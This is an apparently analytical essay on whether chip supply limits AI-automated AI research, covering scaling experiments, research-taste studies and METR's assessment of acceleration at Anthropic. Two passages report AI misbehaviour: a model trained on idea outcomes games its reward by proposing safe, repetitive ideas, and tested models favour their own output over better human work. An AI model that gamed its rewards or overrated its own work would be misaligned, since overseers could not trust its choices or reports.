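To estimate σ, a trial would have to vary labour as well. Suppose 60 researchers try to train a small model more efficiently, and each is randomly assigned a number of chips and a number of weeks. If labour can replace compute, people with few chips and many weeks should do about as well as people with many chips and few weeks. If the two are strong complements, extra weeks should mainly help people with plenty of chips.

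Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han's comparison of data and model designs is a modest version of the second idea.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run some. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the evidence they would like AI companies to produce. They acknowledged that it would be expensive and suggested using AI systems in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

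The survey would estimate α well but σ poorly, because σ hardly affects the result of a doubling. A trial with AI researchers could vary labour a thousandfold, which is enough to tell a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1. Such a trial would be affordable only with small models, and Ho and Whitfill warn that only an organisation with enough compute for a frontier training run could check whether the resulting methods work at that scale.

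## Whether new methods must be tested near full scale

If methods that help small models also help large ones, experimenting on small models would make both automated research and trials of it far cheaper. At the prices used earlier, a test with 10²⁰ operations costs about $220, while one with 10²³ operations, or 1% of a 10²⁵-operation training run, costs about $220,000.

How large tests must be also determines whether better software eases a shortage of chips. In his Forethought article, Davidson points out that when training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. But if every test has to use 1% of the compute in the largest run, better software doesn't allow more tests. The second estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which labour can hardly replace compute, assumes that researchers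 need tests of this kind.

### Methods that gain from scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, examines which past methods depended on scale. It calls a method compute-independent if it brings similar gains in small and large models, and compute-dependent if it does little for small models, or even harms them, but greatly helps large ones. A gain of 2× means a model reaches the same loss with half the compute.

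Researchers used earlier papers to estimate the gains from seven methods, then tested five of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2. One of the untested methods was mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation. Rotary encoding represents word order, layer normalisation rescales signals inside the network, and FlashAttention does the usual attention calculation faster.

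| Method | XLab's label | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
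| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1× (but 2–4× faster) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three together | independent | no estimate | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. The 99% figure seems to come from comparing the raw multipliers. Because gains from successive methods multiply, comparing their logarithms is fairer, and on that scale XLab's estimates give 86–89%.

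XLab's experiments are weaker evidence than its survey of earlier papers. They left out the Transformer and mixture of experts, which account for most of the estimated gain. When the model roughly doubled in size, the two compute-dependent methods they included went from harmful to roughly neutral. Even that result is unclear, because both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by XLab's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The supposedly compute-independent methods also lost much of their benefit in the larger model.

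Training loss is also the wrong measure for multi-query attention, whose purpose is to make a trained model more efficient to run. In the original tests, it made generating text about 12 times faster. A commenter on Josephson's post adds that researchers could predict this efficiency gain in large models from simple calculations, without training one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that gains depend on scale. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues changed parts of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older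 LSTM design, gave 21.7×, but together the changes gave only 7.9×. Adding published estimates for better data, mixture of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total below 100×.

They then trained models of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

C is training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest possible loss on this text. The exponent a is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. On these curves, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

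Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets of about 10²² operations and combining them with published estimates gives a total gain of 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes 352×, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7×. The changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale together contribute only 2.6×. The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms.

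The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the method extrapolates about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, though data may explain more of recent progress than model design does.

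If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would lose the gains from using known methods at larger and larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, estimates this loss using an earlier version of the study. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of that slower progress came from the one-off switch to Transformers.

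This doesn't necessarily mean that future progress on fixed chips would be slow. As Forethought also argues, methods that were worthless at 10¹⁸ operations may become useful in larger runs, so there could be more to discover with today's chips than there was with past ones. If so, progress at a smaller scale is a poor guide to how much remains to be found at today's scale.

### Finding a method and confirming it

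A method can become more valuable with scale and still be easy to find in a small model. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons, at about 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM. A run of that size costs less than a cent and would have been enough to show that the Transformer was better, though not that it would become hundreds of times as efficient at larger scales.

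The commenter on Josephson's post makes the same point about the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention. Their inventors found all three with runs of about 10¹⁹ operations or fewer, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations and added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which would cost about $90 at the prices used here. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, often because they did the same calculation more efficiently, although testing some of them took many chips for a short time.

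Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. The true number could be higher, because researchers working under a cap would have used compute more sparingly.

But the catalogue leaves out failed ideas, later tests of successful methods in larger models, and anything that closed companies kept secret. Compute requirements are also rising. If they kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, the median innovation that used a significant amount of compute would take 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which would cost about $2.2 million.

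The catalogue therefore mostly measures how much compute it takes to find a method, while large tests are said to be needed mainly to confirm that the method works. Even under XLab's definition, researchers can discover a compute-dependent method in a small model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

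Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 19 modifications with a standard Transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. Six appeared to help, but only two passed a strict statistical test that corrected for the number of comparisons. They then tried 12 of the modifications in a model with 3 billion parameters, which took about nine times as much chip time. One of the two that had passed the test failed to train at this size in all three attempts, though it might have trained with different settings.

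Of the nine modifications that did finish training at the larger size, those that had helped the smaller model still helped, and those that had hurt it still hurt. The ranking of the helpful ones changed completely, partly because the differences between them were small compared with chance variation. In this study, the smaller test was good at rejecting bad ideas but poor at ranking good ones, and it missed a serious failure.

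How much extra labour helps depends on how many ideas need a large test. Suppose a company screens 1,000 ideas with 10²⁰ operations each, then retests the best 20 with 10²³ operations each. Screening costs about $0.2 million and retesting costs $4.4 million. If automated researchers supply ten times as many ideas and the company still retests only 20, the total cost rises by 43%. If ten times as many ideas also pass screening and need retesting, the total cost rises tenfold.

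AI agents can already find improvements by running small-scale experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent experiment on a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. Both models were small, so the result gives little evidence about how many of the 20 would help a frontier model.

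### Forecasting large runs from small ones

Companies can avoid some large tests by measuring how a method's benefit changes with scale. Suppose an existing method has a loss 1.00 above the minimum at 10¹⁸ operations, and this excess falls by 15% with every tenfold increase in compute. A new method's excess is 1.05 at 10¹⁸ operations but falls by 18% with each tenfold increase. The new method does worse in tests at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, but if both trends continue, it will overtake the existing method soon after 10¹⁹. At 10²⁴ operations, its excess loss would be 0.32, compared with 0.38 for the existing method.

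The forecast depends on measuring the trend very precisely. If the new method's excess loss really falls by 16% per tenfold increase, the new method doesn't overtake the existing one until about 10²², and if the loss falls by 15%, the new method never overtakes it.

Kaplan's scaling laws are an example of such a forecast going wrong. Within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, their recommended balance between model size and data was about as good as Chinchilla's, and the two recommendations diverged only for larger models. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the experiments, the way the team counted parameters, and a training setting the team had kept constant. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) concludes more generally that small runs alone can't establish whether a result holds at larger scale, so researchers have to check with larger runs.

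A model can also perform badly despite a low loss. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one change to the attention mechanism raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score on 12 tests of ability by 16 percentage points. A company that forecast only the loss would have underestimated the damage.

Better experimental technique can make small runs more reliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports training over 20,000 models to test whether training datasets rank in the same order on small models as on large ones. With ordinary learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. Using much lower learning rates for the small models raised it above 0.92.

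Some methods also behave consistently across model sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer way of updating a model during training, needed 10–15% fewer tokens than the standard method to reach the same loss. The researchers tested five model sizes between 100 million and 4 billion parameters. A company could reasonably refine such a method with small runs and check it with an occasional large one.

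Forecasting is less developed for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study it. They fitted a curve that rises and then levels off:

success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

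C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Some methods looked better early on but had a lower ceiling. Researchers can use the curve to spot and drop these methods before they use their full compute budget.

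This forecast covered only a doubling of compute, and it predicted how the same model would continue to improve, not how a larger one would behave. It therefore saves much less compute than a pretraining test a thousandth the size of the final run.

Newer evidence is mixed even over that short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) fitted curves to two reinforcement-learning runs, then continued both to nearly twice the compute. Mathematics scores followed the forecasts, but forecasts for coding and planning were much less reliable. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving by about the same amount with each doubling of compute, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so no single type of curve fit both.

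Very small models may be useless for testing some kinds of reinforcement learning, because the training reinforces successful attempts and a model that never succeeds at a task produces none. Epoch AI suggests that training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, even though the same approach became very important in much larger models.

### Did progress continue without near-frontier tests?

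Davidson offers a historical argument against the need for large tests. In the decade before his 2025 Forethought article, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near frontier scale. If these experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

Published research supports the claim that tests fell behind the frontier in compute. The compute used for the innovations Barnett studied grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for the training of notable models. Over ten years at those rates, a typical innovation's experiments would shrink about 125-fold relative to the training run of a notable model. Given Barnett's margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from 7-fold to about 2,700-fold.

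The same experiments would have grown about 10,000-fold in absolute terms. In reply to Davidson, Josephson similarly argues that a test on hundreds of H100s is small for a leading company but enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and may be large enough to show which methods benefit from scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, tests could keep growing like this only if researchers ran fewer of them. But the largest training run would stop growing too, so the tests might not need to grow.

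Showing that progress didn't slow is harder. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same method. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Measured progress could therefore stay steady even while researchers discovered new methods more slowly.

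Research labour also grew, perhaps tenfold by Davidson's later guess, while the number of near-frontier experiments fell only slightly. If the decade began with 25% more of these experiments than today and a tenth of today's labour, the production function, with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights today, implies that progress was about a quarter as fast as it is now. Extra labour could easily have hidden the effect of scarcer experiments, even if labour and experiments were fairly strong complements. The history is mainly evidence against the extreme view that progress is proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments.

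### A test that could settle the matter

An AI company could run an especially informative version of the scaling studies that Ho and Whitfill proposed. The company would test several hundred proposed methods at a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of full size, use the results to predict each method's benefit at larger scale, and record the predictions before running the larger tests.

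The company would also have to retest a random sample of the ideas that failed in small models. Companies normally drop such ideas, so they would rarely notice a method that hurts small models but helps large ones. Retesting 20 rejected ideas with 10²³ operations each would cost about $4.4 million, which a leading company could easily afford. Full-size runs of 10²⁵ operations would cost $22 million each, so the company could afford only a few.

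If researchers could identify nearly all the best methods, including unfamiliar ones, from runs at a thousandth of full size, they could search widely with a fixed number of chips and save large runs for a few final checks. If many of the best methods turned out to be in the sample rejected after small runs, researchers would need large runs to find good ideas as well as to confirm them, and automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Small runs might also prove reliable for data and training methods but not for reinforcement learning. Automated researchers could then work mainly in the areas where small runs were reliable, and their speed would depend on how many improvements were left to find there.

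## Whether better choice of ideas can replace experiments

Besides making each experiment cheaper, a company can run fewer experiments on ideas that fail. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and testing an idea takes 10²³ operations, which cost about $220,000. On average, the company runs 20 tests for every success, at a cost of $4.4 million. If its researchers get better at choosing ideas, so that one tested idea in ten works, each success costs $2.2 million and the same chips produce twice as many successes. If they instead think of ten times as many ideas of the same quality, each test still has a one-in-twenty chance of success, so a success still costs $4.4 million.

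It is plausible that one in twenty ideas tried turns out to be an improvement. Andrej Karpathy's AI agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or one in 35. Zhao and colleagues tried 19 modifications, and only two, or about one in ten, passed their strict statistical test.

Research taste is the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the compute. In the production function, doubling the share of experiments that succeed has the same effect as doubling experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.37 times as fast with the same labour. If labour were so abundant that only chips limited research, the same doubling would make progress almost twice as fast. But researchers who succeed once in twenty tries could become at most 20 times as efficient by avoiding every failure. Any further gain would have to come from ideas that bring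 larger improvements.

### Ratings before and after the experiment

A Stanford group has run the most careful comparisons of human and AI research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers who work on language software each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models, which means changing the instructions a model receives without retraining it. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 researchers rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The raters scored the human ideas slightly higher for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

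The human writers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The AI agent wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, so running the agent longer would mostly have produced repeats.

The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups put the same ideas in the top and bottom quarters. The groups agreed 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ratings this inconsistent can't reliably predict which ideas will work.

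To test the ideas, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. Each researcher picked some topics and received a random idea from those topics without knowing its source. They could change details such as the test data but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and a short paper, and 58 reviewers rated the results without knowing whose ideas they were.

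| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. They also ended lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The results show that experts had overrated the AI's ideas, but don't establish that the human ideas were better.

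Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Once they saw the experiments, they could tell whether it did, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that they had overlooked. Some of the AI's plans were also unrealistic. Six of them called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion. In most cases, ratings from before and after the experiments were only weakly related. The AI proposals that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less afterward.

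These results show a failure of judgement, but in this field a company could make up for it by testing every idea. Labour was the main cost, at roughly $2,700 in pay per project, because testing a prompt only takes queries to an existing model. Automated researchers could remove most of that cost. They couldn't remove most of the cost of testing an idea that needs $220,000 worth of chips, so a company has to choose which of those ideas to test.

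### Choosing with the help of results

Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model that never saw how its ideas performed. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models this feedback by building a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each used it for about ten rounds. In each round after the first, the model saw earlier results and proposed both new ideas and variations on ideas that had worked.

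One task, taken from a public project, was to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The best AI recipe reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting code. The best human entry took 2.1 minutes, but contributors had been improving it since 2024. The other task was to improve a reinforcement-learning method that teaches a small model mathematics. The AI's best version raised the model's score from 48.0% to 69.4%, about the same as the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course.

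Most of the new ideas probably did worse than the code they started from. In the GPT-2 task, the starting code reached a loss of 3.255 in the time allowed. GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms averaged 3.894, although its best reached 3.170. Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 3.419, and its best reached 3.141. A few very bad runs may have pulled the averages up, but the models couldn't tell in advance which of their ideas were good.

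The models chose better ideas after seeing results. GPT-5 found much better recipes when it could learn from earlier rounds than when it wrote the same number of ideas without feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while the other two models soon stopped.

This search was affordable because the tests were tiny. Each GPT-2 experiment used eight chips for 25 minutes, which costs about $7 at $2 per chip-hour, so testing 800 ideas cost roughly $5,000. At $220,000 per test, the same search would cost $176 million. Si and colleagues didn't check whether the winning ideas also help larger models.

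They also tried to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas by rewarding it according to the results. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas didn't. At the start of training, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The model had learned to avoid failure by proposing safe ideas. A company that rewarded automated researchers only for their hit rate could have the same problem, because a high hit rate is of little use if every success is small or already known.

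### Predicting the winner without a test

Inference Magazine concedes that a shortage of chips would matter much less if an AI could predict experimental results much better than the best humans. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, made the first benchmark for this skill. They collected pairs of methods from conference papers and asked which method in each pair had done better on a set of tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer method.

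Untuned models, including OpenAI's o3, scored around 50%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh, because they asked each question twice with the order of the two ideas swapped and counted the answer as wrong if the model picked a different idea the second time. Under this rule, tossing a coin each time would score only 25%.

The tuned system and 25 human experts also judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts for each topic. The system got 29 right (64.4%), while a majority vote of the experts got 22 (48.9%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, but this is weak evidence of skill, because the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would average 69%.

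The experts also agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five members had guessed at random. On these pairs, they showed almost no ability to pick the better idea. But they spent only nine minutes on each pair, and researchers at an AI company may do better because they know their own code and recent results.

A company needs predictions about new ideas, including bad ones, but published papers mostly describe methods that worked. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects in the Stanford execution study, each between a new idea and an existing method. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If 21 of the new ideas had lost, always predicting that the new idea would lose would also have scored 63.6%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't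 show that the system can reliably judge unfamiliar ideas.

Even modest accuracy could save a lot of compute. Suppose again that one idea in twenty works, and that a predictor shown one good and one bad idea picks the good one 64% of the time. If a company draws two ideas at random, the chance that exactly one works is 9.5%, and the chance that both do is 0.25%. The idea the predictor prefers then works with probability

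0.25% + 9.5% × 0.64 = 6.3%

The company needs about 16 tests per success instead of 20, or 21% fewer. It would need fewer still if it ranked a large pool of ideas and tested only the top few. The table shows the hit rates from doing this, assuming the predictor's scores for good and bad ideas follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Accuracy on pairs | Test the preferred idea of two | Test the top 10% of a large pool | Test the top 1% |
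|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 64% | 6.3% | 10% | 16% |
| 77% | 7.6% | 19% | 38% |

With a predictor that is 64% accurate, testing only the top-ranked tenth of ideas halves the compute per success, and with 77% accuracy it cuts the compute to about a quarter. The last column is less reliable, because a few bad ideas that the predictor rates highly could fill the top 1%.

More ideas of the same average quality therefore become useful once a company has some way to rank them, because a larger pool lets it be more selective about which ideas get a fixed number of tests. But the extra ideas have to be distinct, and an agent that repeats itself as often as the one from 2024 would add few that are.

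Nobody has yet shown that choosing ideas better reduces the number of experiments a working research programme needs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small tuned models predict which ideas will do better at least as well as frontier models do, but it does not establish how much these models would help researchers shortlist ideas.

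Training a model on people's opinions of ideas also helps. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated AI ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a small model trained on their ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models. The scientists also favoured ideas like their own. A company that trained its AI on such ratings might reproduce its experts' preferences, which the Stanford experiments suggest are a poor guide to results.

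### How much research taste is worth

The fast acceleration in *AI 2027* relies heavily on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated its value by surveying eight AI researchers, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The survey asked them to compare a staff made up entirely of top researchers with one made up entirely of median researchers. The median answer was a 6.25-fold advantage for the top staff, including a 3.25-fold advantage from better choice of experiments.

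Real companies already employ some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this gain to its square root. Their forecast therefore uses a 2.5-fold gain over today's staff. The same adjustment reduces the gain from better choice of experiments to about 1.8-fold. On these figures, giving every researcher the best human taste in choosing experiments would be worth a little less than doubling the chips, if chips were the only constraint.

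The evidence is weak because it rests on eight people's guesses about how a hypothetical company would perform. All eight were friends of the forecasters, and nobody checked their answers against records of which researchers' experiments had succeeded.

Good taste is also hard to tell from luck. Suppose 100 equally able researchers each test 20 ideas, and each idea has a one-in-twenty chance of working. About 36 of them will have no successes, and about eight will have three or more. Their colleagues could easily conclude that those eight have exceptional taste. Real differences in taste would show up over hundreds of experiments, but few researchers get to run that many at $220,000 each.

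Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much larger gains from AI whose taste is better than any human's. They think that at the limits of intelligence, better choice of experiments alone could make research at least 1,000 times as productive as when the best humans choose them. Avoiding failures can't explain a gain that large. If the best humans succeed once in twenty tries, avoiding every failure would make research 20 times as productive, and the remaining factor of 50 would have to come from experiments that each lead to far larger improvements. A superhuman researcher might find such experiments, but a survey about differences between human employees can't show whether they exist.

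### Growing backlogs and first attempts

Scientists in many fields now report having more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with one of the study's leaders.

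*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026, *Scientific American*) notes that AI is helping less in the laboratory. We would expect this if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Many of the scientists surveyed work with cells or chemicals, and faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. AI researchers test their ideas on computers, so the survey is only a loose guide to their situation.

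A backlog can also grow because AI suggests many weak hypotheses and scientists can't tell which to discard, even if they have enough equipment to test all the good ones. The survey counted hypotheses but didn't measure how many were worth testing, so it can't show whether the backlog comes from a shortage of experiments or an excess of bad ideas.

Scientists seem to choose many of their research ideas themselves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When working on a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They may have had good reason not to rely on the AI's judgement, or they may have preferred their own questions.

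Epoch AI found more direct signs of poor judgement when it tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included planning research projects and designing graphics, and Epoch AI graded the models' work by the standard it applies to employees. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task.

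In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at identifying the most important findings. They also favored their own output over better human work. A model with that bias would be a bad judge of whether its own idea or a colleague's should get the compute.

Some of these faults may be fairly easy to fix. In the Stanford search system, models proposed new ideas round after round and improved on their first attempts. But every attempt there received a score, whereas a model writing a research plan has to recognise for itself that its first version isn't good enough. Epoch AI's work also consists largely of analysis and writing, so it is an imperfect guide to how models would choose machine-learning experiments.

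### A shortage of tests or a shortage of judgement?

The evidence suggests that poor judgment about ideas and expensive experiments both limit research, and that each makes the other worse. Experts and AI systems misjudge many ideas, so research needs more tests than it would with better judgment. Where tests are expensive, experts and AI systems also have fewer results to learn from. Judgment improved most clearly in models that had been given many results, either 6,000 published comparisons or the scores from earlier rounds of a search.

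Old results may not be enough for accurate predictions. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it was more capable and knew more about recent research. A company whose researchers moved on to unfamiliar methods would probably have to go on running experiments just to keep its predictions accurate.

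AI sometimes predicts better than experts which research ideas will work, as Chan and colleagues say, but the gain so far is far too small to replace experiments. At the accuracies measured on published and unpublished ideas, using AI to screen a large pool might produce two to four times as many successes from the same chips. That would help a company short of compute a great deal, and it could add to the savings from smaller or better-run experiments.

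AI companies may be able to predict results more accurately than the academic studies did because they have records of their own failed experiments. A model needs examples of failed ideas to learn to identify bad ones before anyone tests them, and published papers contain few such examples. A company that has run tens of thousands of experiments could train a model on all of them, including those its researchers abandoned without writing up. No company appears to have published how well such a model predicts the results of new experiments.

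## What happened at AI companies as AI took over research work

If experiments set the pace, a company's models should improve only a little faster once AI does much of its research labour. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so researchers could look for an effect on how fast models improved. But no company has published a test in which it added AI labour and kept its number of chips constant. The available evidence is trends in model improvement from a period when the companies were also buying many more chips.

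### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data.

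The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

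The estimate depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses them, and other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

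In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may simply have made a change OpenAI had made earlier. OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025.

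This would also help explain the lower figure for all developers, because OpenAI's gains had already made the earlier trend steeper. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

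Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that forecast too. The forecast could therefore mean that extra labour can replace experiments, or only that Anthropic will have enough chips. METR studied a company whose chip supply was growing fast, and did not hold experiment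 compute constant.

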